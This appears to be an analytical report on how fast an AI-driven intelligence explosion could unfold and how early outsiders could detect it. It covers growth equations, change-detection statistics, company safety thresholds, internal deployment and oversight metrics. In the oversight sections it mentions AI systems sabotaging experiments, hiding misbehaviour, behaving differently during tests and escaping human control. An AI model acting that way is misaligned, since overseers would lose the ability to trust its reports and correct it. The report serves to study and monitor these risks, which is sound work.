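A(t) is software quality now, and A(t − D) is software quality one delay, D, earlier. Any fixed delay, however short, provably prevents A from becoming infinite at a finite date. During any period of length D, the AI systems doing the research are ones whose quality people could already have measured when the period began. Their output over that period is therefore finite, and the same reasoning applies to each later period.

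Finite growth can still be extremely fast. With a delay of three months and r = 1.386, the number of completed doublings eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that stage, if software quality had doubled 20 times by some date, it would have doubled a total of about 40 times half a year later.

But the delay does help earlier on. In a rough numerical solution of the equation with Li and colleagues' starting values, nine doublings take about 31 months with the delay and about 15 without it. (The 15 months is less than 17 because their starting values use 4.5 months as the initial pace, which already quickens during the first doubling.) So a training time that stayed at three months would roughly double the time available.

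Companies would have strong reasons to shorten the training delay. They can train an existing model further instead of starting again, or use more efficient methods to reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these workarounds can go. Li and colleagues' proof covers only systems in which every improvement is subject to this delay. A system that could also improve by a faster route would need a separate mathematical analysis.

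### Software, chips and factories

The delays discussed so far concern software. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of explosion by how much of the industry AI has to take over. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems take over only AI research. In an AI-technology explosion, they also do the research behind better chips. In a full-stack explosion, AI systems and robots also build the chips and factories and mine the raw materials.

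| Explosion | Main time lags | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model, less for later improvements to it | About 50% |
| AI-technology | The same, plus months to fit new technology into factories and many months to make enough chips | About 75% |
| Full-stack | All of these, plus years to build new factories | About 90% |

The odds are rough judgements by Davidson and colleagues, who assume that AI has already taken over the work in question and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

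A full-stack explosion is the kind most likely to accelerate, but also the slowest to start and the easiest to see from outside. It is almost bound to accelerate eventually, because robots that can build more robots and factories double their own numbers. But it has to wait for construction, at least at first. In what Davidson and colleagues call the gradual scenario, software and chip research are not enough to start the explosion, and it begins at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024. People would then have years before it became extremely fast.

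They find two other scenarios fairly plausible. In the bumpy one, a software explosion stops after a roughly thousandfold improvement, and slower explosions in hardware follow later. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold over months, and the resulting technology shortens the delays in making chips and building factories.

The bumpy scenario is less reassuring than it sounds, because its thousandfold improvement is ten doublings, one more than in the seventeen-month example. If nine doublings were enough for people to lose control, a later pause would not help them. Otherwise, the pause might be the best warning they ever got, because they would have seen a software explosion and still have time to prepare for the next stage.

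### What could slow it down

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could prevent a software explosion or stretch it out.

The equation already includes diminishing returns, through β and sometimes λ. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r by comparing past research effort with progress in three subfields. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% credible intervals are wide. The first runs from 0.727 up to 2.094, and the second from about 0.4 up to 2.7. Only the third, which runs from about 1.1 up to 3.2, lies entirely above 1.

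The next table repeats the earlier calculation, which is only arithmetic, for both ends of the first interval to show how this uncertainty affects the length of the window. It keeps β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.727 | 121% | About 8 years |
| 1 | 100% | About 3 years 5 months |
| 1.386 | 76% | About 17 months |
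| 2.094 | 46% | About 8 months |

A single credible interval for a single subfield therefore allows anything from eight months to eight years. At the top of the table, progress slows down, so there is no explosion. At the bottom, a government that needed nine months to notice and respond would be too late.

Li and colleagues converted the same interval into probabilities by assuming that the logarithm of r follows a particular bell-shaped curve. This gives a 74% probability that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to the model's limit is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average is infinite because values of r barely above 1 lead to extremely long waits. Li and colleagues stress that these figures check the calculation but don't validate the assumed curve. Still, the wide range of times shows why a single date is a poor summary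 of what researchers know.

The interval may also be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly during the years that Ho and Whitfill studied, so some of the progress that looks like better software may have depended on more hardware. Chan and colleagues warn that r would then be lower on a fixed stock of machines. However, most estimates ignore improvements made after the main stage of training, so r could be higher. Counting researchers by the number of people who publish on a topic could bias the estimate in either direction.

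The average value of λ, 1.40, is also odd. It means that twice as many researchers make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Ord, like most others, assumes that λ is at most 1. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.386, β would be about 0.72, and each doubling would take 82% as long as the last instead of 76%. The tenfold speed-up would then take about 23 months. So even someone who knew r exactly could be wrong about the length of the window by half a year.

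The second friction is computing power, which could stop a software explosion altogether. Researchers need it to run the experiments that test new ideas. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence Chan and colleagues cite suggests that a software explosion is impossible. More efficient software would not solve this problem by itself, because it would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the training runs they have to keep up with by the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI systems might get better at this. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell which effect is stronger.

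A shortage of training data is less of an obstacle for AI research than for many other fields. Text from the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. But in mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own attempts, since a computer can check whether an answer is right. AI systems could test changes to AI software in a similar way, whereas in biology they might have to wait for cells to grow. An explosion could therefore be fast in computing and much slower elsewhere, which might postpone the point of no return if losing control required abilities outside computing.

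The fourth friction is time, mainly the months a training run takes. Tasks that AI systems can't do would also delay the rest of the research, though Chan and colleagues find only indirect evidence of how much. The growth equation applies to full automation, where no such tasks remain. A real company might automate 95% of its research and then take years to automate the last 5%, but it would probably still make faster progress during those years than it does now.

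### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad argues that the idea of a singularity rests on assumptions that are too strong. He is willing to grant that machines could reach roughly human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. He says such growth would be extraordinary, so people should consider it improbable until its advocates provide extraordinary evidence.

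He also gives a reason for doubt, which is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are close to the surface and easy to fool, and each one after that takes longer to catch. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one. The productivity of computer chip research also fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chip performance still doubled about every two years for decades, but only because companies spent vastly more on research.

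The growth equation partly answers Thorstad, although Chan and colleagues do not present it as a reply. β measures falling productivity, so the equation already accounts for it. The remaining question is whether the workforce would grow fast enough to make up for it.

Chips illustrate the difference. At one doubling every two years, performance doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of performance, roughly the figure Davidson and colleagues give for hardware research. So r was far above 1 in the industry Thorstad uses to show diminishing returns. Chip performance didn't explode, because better chips did not produce more chip researchers, whom companies had to hire and pay. If AI systems did the research, better performance would add to the workforce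 directly.

This comparison has limits. The figure of five includes spending on equipment as well as thinking, and it would be lower for thinking alone. It also describes the past, whereas Thorstad's deeper point is that rapid growth often stops. World population growth, for example, accelerated for much of the twentieth century, but demographers now expect the population to level off. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1, but don't know how much progress would come first. Economists have tested such equations mostly on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates an explosion would involve.

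Thorstad has a good case for putting the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an explosion is certain or that it would run to godlike intelligence. But he is arguing against the claim that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and the window could be short without that, because people might lose control much earlier. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would pack ten years of progress into each year. Doubts about whether growth could continue through many orders of magnitude are a reason to distrust Bostrom's timescale of hours and the last few weeks of the seventeen-month example. They are a much weaker reason to distrust its first year, when software quality improves about tenfold and more than half the time passes.

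## How soon acceleration could be told from steady growth

During the first year of the seventeen-month example, people might not know that progress was accelerating, because the acceleration at first looks almost exactly like the steady growth before it.

### Why the curve looks ordinary at first

Growth that becomes infinite at a finite date is hyperbolic, and its rate is inversely proportional to the time left before that date. The rate is only 11% higher than at the start when a tenth of the time has gone, twice as high at the halfway point, and ten times as high when nine tenths has gone.

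The next table shows values calculated from the growth equation. Both curves start at a pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, and the accelerating curve uses the earlier value of ε, 0.39.

| Months since the start | Software quality, steady growth | Software quality, accelerating growth | Growth rate of the accelerating curve, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 times |
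| 6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 times |
| 9 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 2.2 times |
| 12 | 6.3 | 26 | 3.6 times |
| 15 | 10 | 380 | 10 times |

The accelerating curve reaches its limit at 16.65 months, compared with 18.75 months in the earlier example, because 4.5 months is here the doubling time implied by the growth rate on the first day, rather than the time the first doubling takes.

The curves for steady and accelerating growth differ by 5% after three months and 25% after six. The accelerating curve has no sudden bend to look for, because the growth rate of a hyperbola rises continuously. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) makes this point about human population.

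Changing the scale of a graph can help distinguish exponential from hyperbolic growth. The logarithm of an exponential rises in a straight line, while the reciprocal of a simple hyperbola (1 divided by its size) falls in a straight line. *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017) recommends plotting reciprocals for this reason, but the method needs a wide range of data, since almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short stretch. In the AI example, A^(−0.39) falls in a straight line, but the exponent depends on ε, so the observer would have to know ε before drawing the graph.

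Ord distinguishes accelerating growth from infinite growth, so even a clear upward bend would not prove that a mathematical singularity lay ahead, though this hardly matters for a warning.

### An observer with perfect records

A test for acceleration can give a false alarm when progress is steady, or it can miss a real acceleration. Collecting more data makes both errors rarer but leaves less time to respond.

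Li and colleagues calculate how long an ideal observer would have to wait. In their model of randomly timed improvements, each one multiplies software quality by 1 + h, so h is 0.01 for a 1% improvement. The average rate of arrival is proportional to A^ε, so its logarithm goes up by the same amount each time:

ℓ = ε × log(1 + h)

With ε at 0.39, a 1% improvement raises the arrival rate by about 0.4% and a doubling raises it by 31%.

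Besides having a perfect record of the improvements, the observer knows the starting rate and ℓ. Only one thing is unknown: whether the rate has stayed constant or has been rising since the first day of the record. After n improvements, the observer decides once. To keep the chance of either error down to a chosen level, the observer needs about this many improvements:

n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

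Here z is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the chosen error level in one tail of a bell curve. For a 5% error level, z is 1.645, so the first factor is 3.19.

The formula follows from how evidence builds up:

1. If progress is accelerating, the logarithm of the arrival rate has risen by kℓ after k improvements. The next waiting time contributes evidence in proportion to the square of that rise, (kℓ)².
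2. The squares from 1 to n add up to about n³/3, so the whole record holds S = ℓ²n³/3 of evidence.
3. The observer computes a score, the logarithm of how much more probable the record is under acceleration than under steady growth. The score has a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of √S. Its average is S/2 if progress is accelerating and −S/2 if it is steady.
4. With the dividing line at zero, each average is √S/2 standard deviations away from it. Setting √S/2 equal to z gives ℓ²n³ = 12z², which rearranges to the formula.

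Because the evidence grows with the cube of the number of improvements, the early part of the record adds little. About half of the evidence comes from the last fifth of the improvements.

The formula also gives the share of the expected time to the singularity that has passed when the observer decides, which is 1 − exp(−(12z²ℓ)^(1/3)). This works out to 39% for improvements of 1%, 65% for 10% and 87% for doublings, leaving about 10, 6 and 2.4 months respectively. The formula is accurate only when ℓ is small, but Li and colleagues also computed exact values, which are slightly worse for the observer. The table's columns for software quality and the speed of progress are calculated from their figures.

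| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average month of the decision | Software quality by then | Speed of progress by then | Share of the expected time used | Average months left (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 3.6 times | 1.7 times | 40% | 10.1 (9.4 to 10.8) |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 17 times | 3 times | 67% | 5.6 (4.4 to 6.9) |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 512 times | 11 times | 91% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.8) |
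| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 100,000 times | 89 times | 99% | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.6) |

The last column gives the months left until the model's limit, not until the point of no return. If the point of no return comes when software quality reaches 64 times its starting level, the observer would on average have about seven months left if progress came in steps of 1%, and about two if it came in steps of 10%. If progress came in doublings, the decision would be about two months late.

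Measuring growth in small steps helps because random variation averages out over many waits. A random wait of this kind has a 5% chance of being more than three times its average length, so nine waits provide only weak evidence, but 130 provide strong evidence. Li and colleagues note that a coarser version of a record can't support a better test than the full record, which is why finer observation can give an earlier warning.

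The size of the individual improvements may matter more than how detailed the records are. If progress comes in 1% improvements, the time to each doubling is the sum of about 70 short waits, so it varies fairly little by chance. A rough calculation suggests that an observer who saw only the doublings could tell acceleration from steady growth after the second one, at about seven months, hardly later than someone who saw every improvement. But if progress comes in leaps, there are no small steps to record. Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to AI research, and Li and colleagues say that h has no direct counterpart in real data.

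### What real observers don't know

The ideal observer knows the starting rate. An observer who doesn't would need about 1.59 times as many improvements for the test, according to a calculation that Li and colleagues have not proved. That would leave about seven and a half months for steps of 1%, just under three months for steps of 10%, and less than two weeks for doublings.

A real observer wouldn't know ℓ either. No fixed number of improvements is enough to detect every possible acceleration, because some are too slight to show up in a record of that length. But while a smaller ε makes the detection delay longer, it lengthens the window proportionally more, so the observer uses up a smaller share of it.

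Measurement error is a more serious problem. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes half the time. METR (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Errors have more typically been about a factor of two in each direction, and somewhat smaller in comparisons between models. Time horizon isn't software quality, but if people could measure software quality only to within a factor of two, a single measurement couldn't distinguish the two curves in the first table until after month nine.

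A statistical reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four kinds of curve to METR's data and found that all four fitted about equally well. The data therefore can't settle which curve to use, and the choice moves the forecast by years. If growth is exponential, the time horizon reaches 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033, while on one of the accelerating curves it does so between July 2028 and March 2032 (both are 95% intervals).

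Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested a method for detecting acceleration in AI capability. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems, into a single scale of capability. Then they simulated histories in which the rate of improvement suddenly doubled. Their program fitted a line with one bend and reported an acceleration if the slope after the bend was at least twice the slope before it. With moderate noise, it detected the change within two to three months.

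The program also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so its advantage over Li and colleagues' ideal observer is smaller than it sounds. This false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the program to flag possible accelerations for people to investigate. The simulated change was also easy to find because the growth rate doubled overnight, whereas in the smooth growth equation it takes more than eight months to double.

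Noise affected detection far more than the size of the acceleration did. An eightfold increase in noise made detection take about four times as long, while a fourfold or eightfold acceleration was at most slightly easier to detect than a doubling. This suggests that better measurements would give more warning than waiting for a more dramatic signal.

In the real data, the program found that capability began rising 1.95 times as fast in April 2024. This was just below the threshold of two, so the program would not have flagged it. Ho and colleagues think the faster progress of the following year probably came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If so, the program had found a real acceleration, but it came from a new technique rather than from AI systems speeding up their own development, and the capability curve alone can't distinguish between these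 causes.

### Watching continuously

Unlike the ideal observer, a real monitor doesn't know when an acceleration would have started and must decide again whenever new data arrive. Each repeat of an ordinary test adds another chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 5% each time, twenty tests on separate batches of data have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

Statisticians have developed methods for this problem under the name of sequential change detection. The classic one is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s. Suppose improvements normally arrive every two days on average, about the starting rate for 1% improvements in the example, and the monitor is looking for a doubling of that rate. Each wait gets a score:

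score = 0.69 − (length of the wait ÷ usual wait)

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. A two-day wait scores −0.31, a one-day wait 0.19 and a half-day wait 0.44. The monitor keeps a running total of these scores, resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative, and raises the alarm when it passes a threshold. While progress is steady, the total keeps falling back to zero. If the rate doubles, the total rises by an average of 0.19 per improvement.

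A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay, and *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) treats this trade-off as the central problem of the field. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 proposal to compare methods that have the same average time between false alarms by their expected delay in the worst case. Lorden proved that CUSUM is nearly optimal by this criterion when false alarms are rare. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) notes that George Moustakides later showed it is exactly optimal.

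False alarms can be made much rarer without adding much delay. By the standard approximation, a threshold of 5.2 gives the monitor in this example an average of at least a year between false alarms, and it would detect a doubling of the rate after about 27 improvements, or just under four weeks. A threshold of 7.5 raises that average to at least ten years and adds only 12 improvements to the delay, or about 12 days at the doubled rate. But if each improvement were a doubling of software quality, those 12 would take more than two years.

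These figures assume a sudden jump of known size, but an intelligence explosion would speed up gradually. Li and colleagues leave open which continuous alarm is best for their model when the onset is unknown.

AI companies have written simpler rules into their safety policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares these rules at three companies and proposes a common threshold, which is met when an AI model makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. In the smooth version of the example, the pace first reaches five times the starting rate at 13.3 months. If it must stay at or above that level for three months, the threshold is met only ten days before the example's limit. If it only has to average five times the starting rate over three months, the threshold is met about two months before the limit.

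Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which the example reaches at 8.3 months, with half the time still left. The rule counts a rate the company expects as well as one it observes, so in principle Anthropic could act before the data showed any acceleration. Both rules need an agreed trend for comparison, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests taking it from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method.

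### Critical slowing down

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for a sign that would come before the change. A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when nudged. If the bowl gradually becomes shallower, the ball takes longer to return, until one day a nudge sends it over the edge. Similarly, the fluctuations of a lake or a fishery can grow larger and last longer near a tipping point. *Unifying deterministic and stochastic ecological dynamics via a landscape-flux approach* (2021) and many other works call this critical slowing down. Researchers look for it in rising variance and rising autocorrelation, the resemblance between each measurement and the one before.

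*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) explains that the sign, a slowing return to normal, depends on an equilibrium that is losing its stability. Self-accelerating growth has no such equilibrium. When ε is above zero, a lucky burst of progress speeds up everything that follows, so the lead widens instead of fading. After onset, growth therefore doesn't return to normal, and the sign can't appear.

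As onset approaches, progress might take longer to return to its trend after a lucky burst. If people still do most of the research and their number grows steadily, the lead from a burst fades because the burst uses up the easier ideas early. With β at 1.01 and the current pace of progress, half of the lead disappears in about 4.5 months. As AI systems take over more of the work, the feedback offsets some of this loss. Halfway to the threshold for self-acceleration, losing half the lead takes about nine months, and at the threshold the lead never fades. That would be critical slowing down in the strict sense, but it is deduced from the growth equation and has not been tested as an indicator. Using it would require watching several bursts fade over several months each. Collecting that record would take years, and the share of work done by AI would keep changing in the meantime.

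Results from fields where the theory fits better are not encouraging. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, found that some sudden shifts happen without critical slowing down, and that slowing down sometimes appears without a shift. Even when it is present, it is hard to detect statistically. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* adds that in systems with several interacting parts, the usual indicators may appear only very close to the tipping point. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a negative result for the collapse of honey bee colonies.

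Hindsight makes such indicators look better than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) describes simulated systems that collapsed by chance, without approaching a tipping point. Anyone who looked only at the systems that collapsed would often find the supposed warning pattern in their histories. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) points out that researchers can also adjust an indicator until it detects past tipping points and then find that it fails on future ones. There are no past intelligence explosions on which to adjust an indicator.

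### How much time is left

Someone who had detected an acceleration would want to forecast the date of the singularity. Li and colleagues prove that in their model the relative uncertainty of such a forecast never shrinks as the date approaches, even if the observer knows every parameter.

If improvements come as doublings, the time left is between 2.1 and 7.1 times the current expected doubling time in 90% of cases, at every stage. That is about two to seven months when the expected doubling time is one month, and two to seven weeks when it is one week. The range narrows only in proportion to the time remaining. The forecast date also drifts later between improvements and jumps earlier whenever one arrives, so an observer could be reassured by the drift right up to the next jump.

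Real observers must estimate the parameters as well. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) did so from 24 estimates of world population. The doomsday they predicted, 13 November 2026, has now passed. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms gives their equation as dN/dt = a × N^(1 + k), where N is the population and a is a constant. The best value of k is about 1. The equation has the same form as the growth equation for AI, with k in place of ε.

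During the 1970s and 1980s, the forecast was closer to the truth than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). In 1987, Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population did not fall behind the forecast until around 1993. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) reports that the forecast for 2020 was more than 25 billion people, whereas the United Nations estimated about 8.2 billion for 2024.

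But the acceleration had ended long before. IBTimes UK dates the peak in population growth, about 2.3% a year, to 1963, only three years after the forecast appeared. With k at 1, the growth rate on the forecast curve was 1 divided by the number of years left. That was 1.6% in 1963, so the real population was growing faster than the curve and building up a lead. The curve's rate rose to 2% in 1976 and 3% in 1993 while real growth slowed, but the lead did not disappear until 1993. Anyone who compared only the population with the forecast would have thought the forecast was confirmed for thirty years after its central assumption had failed. The growth rate would have shown the problem much earlier, though a few years of slower growth might have looked like noise.

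Some researchers think the demographers who mocked the forecast missed its point. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) argues that a fitted singularity signals a coming change of regime, and that its date should not be taken literally. World population growth did change regime, but it slowed, and it did so 63 years before the forecast date. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) is more sceptical about reading anything into such dates. For example, one calculation placed a singularity in economic output per person in 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008, and the paper considers this closeness essentially a coincidence.

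Von Foerster and his co-authors had two thousand years of data, a far longer record than exists for AI time horizons. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted a curve with a singularity to those time horizons, and the estimated date of the singularity hardly moved from the date assumed before the fit.

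## What is measured inside AI companies, and when outsiders learn of it

If the growth curve bends too late to serve as a warning, the optimist would instead watch how much of the work of AI development is done by AI systems. That share has to grow before the systems can accelerate their own development, and the company that runs them can measure it directly. How much warning outsiders get depends on what the company measures and how soon it tells them.

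### Internal deployment

Companies use new AI systems internally before releasing them to customers, which they do only after safety tests and other preparations, if at all. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues warn that AI systems could take over a substantial part of AI research without anyone outside the companies seeing it.

The time between internal use and release can be months. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three Anthropic models that customers still could not use in early November 2026. One had finished training in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October.

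Such a delay does more harm as progress speeds up. Suppose the public always sees systems six months after the company does. If software quality doubles steadily every 4.5 months, the company is always ahead by a factor of 2.5. On the accelerating curve from the previous section, it is ahead by a factor of about eight at month 12 and about fifty at month 15. At month 15, the public's data would show progress at 2.2 times the starting pace, when the real pace was already ten times the starting pace.

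### Fourteen things to measure

Six months before the September paper, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed fourteen metrics that companies could track. For warning purposes, these fall into four groups.

| Group | Examples | When it would change | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Scores on research tasks, for AI systems alone and in teams with people | Before AI systems do much of the work | Anyone, for released systems |
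| Actual automation | How researchers spend their time; the part AI plays in major decisions; what AI systems may do without approval | While AI systems take over the work, so possibly before onset | The company |
| Oversight | Defects in AI-generated work; attempts by AI systems to subvert research | While AI systems take over the work | The company |
| Spending and staffing | How the company divides its computing power; computing as a share of research costs; number of researchers | While AI systems take over the work, or later | The company, though outsiders can make rough estimates |

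Capability tests come first because a system must be able to do research before anyone can usefully hand research over to it. The scores show that automation is getting closer, but not how close it is, because real research has vaguer goals, longer projects and messier feedback than a test, and most tests cover only programming. Systems may also behave differently during tests, which makes the results weaker evidence about ordinary use.

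In the March paper, Chan and colleagues warn that many of the other metrics lag because they record automation that has already happened. A lagging metric could still change before an intelligence explosion began, because AI systems would probably take over much of the research before progress became self-accelerating.

A bigger problem is that the same rise in the automated share can have very different effects on how fast research can go, depending on how much work is left for people. Suppose that AI systems do 98% of the work in no time, while people need as long as ever for the other 2%. Research then goes at most fifty times as fast as it did without AI. If AI systems take over half of the remaining work, the automated share rises by only one percentage point, but the limit doubles to a hundred times. Going from 1% to 2% raises the limit by only about 1%.

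Spending is easier to measure than research work. One proposed metric is the capital share:

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ all research costs × 100

A company that spends $8 billion of a $10 billion research budget on computing has a capital share of 80%. The figure should rise as machines replace people, but it also rises if the company pays for a larger training run or if chips become more expensive. A better clue is how much computing power the company uses to run AI systems for its own staff compared with its customers. If internal use grows much faster, AI systems are probably doing more of the research, but if both grow together, the company may just be getting bigger.

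Counting researchers could be a misleading way to measure how much work AI systems have taken over. People become more valuable while a few tasks still need them, so a company on the verge of full automation might be hiring as fast as it could.

Companies are most willing to share the figures that reveal least. Chan and colleagues rate benchmark scores and staff surveys as low in sensitivity. They rate how a company divides its computing power and AI's role in major decisions as high, because rivals could learn the company's strategy from them. They suggest that governments could collect sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect companies' secrets but make a sudden change at one company harder to notice. If one of five equally large companies doubled its pace, the industry's average would rise by only 20%.

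A company that feared government intervention could understate how much it had automated, so the March paper recommends that independent organisations check its figures or collect the data themselves.

### The oversight gap

Some of the fourteen metrics concern whether people still understand and control the research. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen even as people do more checking.

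Imagine a company where 200 changes a week need careful review and staff review 180 of them, leaving a gap of 20. A year later, AI systems produce 1,000 changes a week that need review, and staff with better tools review 600. They review more than three times as much as before, but the gap has grown to 400.

Automation could also narrow the gap. AI systems leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor the systems continuously, which no human employee would accept. If AI systems write the routine code, researchers have more time to check it. More capable systems might also make fewer mistakes. But if researchers stop doing the work themselves, they may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice that something is wrong, and there may be fewer researchers. Chan and colleagues report in the September paper that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee.

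A company could measure the gap by randomly sampling AI-generated work and recording the defects found, their severity and how much review each piece had. If defects become more common while the amount of review stays constant, the work needs more oversight than before. The company could also count attempts by AI systems to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour, although the count would leave out undetected attempts.

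The gap matters for timing because the people who check the research are also best placed to notice that it has sped up. If they can no longer follow the work, detection takes longer. The point of no return may also come sooner, since people would already have less control when the pace became extreme.

### Indicators that have already moved

Several indicators at Anthropic changed sharply in 2025 and 2026. AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026, according to company figures quoted by Chan and colleagues. That share can rise by less than 20 more percentage points, so it can't reflect much further change.

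The amount of code has no such ceiling. *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the figure still implies that coding agents more than double an Anthropic researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

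Anthropic also rates how much of its research AI "leads", meaning that AI systems do the work with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August, doubling roughly every month for about five months. That rate cannot continue, because two more doublings would take the share past 100%. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an outsider would want someone else to repeat them.

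In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

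None of these figures shows that progress has become self-accelerating. Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains were still too small for that, relying on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham and colleagues (July 2026). In that paper, acceleration is self-sustaining if AI systems alone are enough to keep progress accelerating, with no growth in the number of researchers, the computing power for training or any other outside input.

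### The ceiling of METR's time horizon

Outsiders have relied heavily on METR's time horizon, which no longer gives usable measurements for the strongest systems. To calculate it, METR gives an AI system many tasks that skilled people have been timed doing. It then fits a curve to the system's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

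The calculation depends on the system failing some tasks. If a system completes nearly all of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% at a task length beyond any that METR has, and a few lucky or unlucky attempts can move the crossing point a long way.

In late 2025, METR thought the top of its estimated range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, more than 20 hours, was probably noise from limited test data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At an 80% success rate, the system's horizon was only 27 minutes. In 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, as *METR Time Horizons* describes. But by May, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above that level were unreliable with its current tasks.

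METR could add longer tasks, but a person has to do each one to find out how long it takes. The time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that rate, it would grow from 16 hours to 256 hours in a year, which is more than six weeks of full-time work. In an intelligence explosion, systems would outgrow their tests even faster, just when people most needed the results.

A combined index can stay useful longer than a single test, because harder benchmarks take over as easier ones stop being informative. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of how the two differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's version includes more programming and other multi-step tasks that AI systems do on their own, while Epoch's depends more on progress in mathematics.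 If so, the AECI is closer to measuring the skills that AI research needs.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. They saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

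Their main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain about this figure and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Progress on the AECI since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress might have looked slower than it was, which would exaggerate the change, or other companies might tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The index also consists mostly of tasks with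 easily checked answers, so it could overstate progress on messier work.

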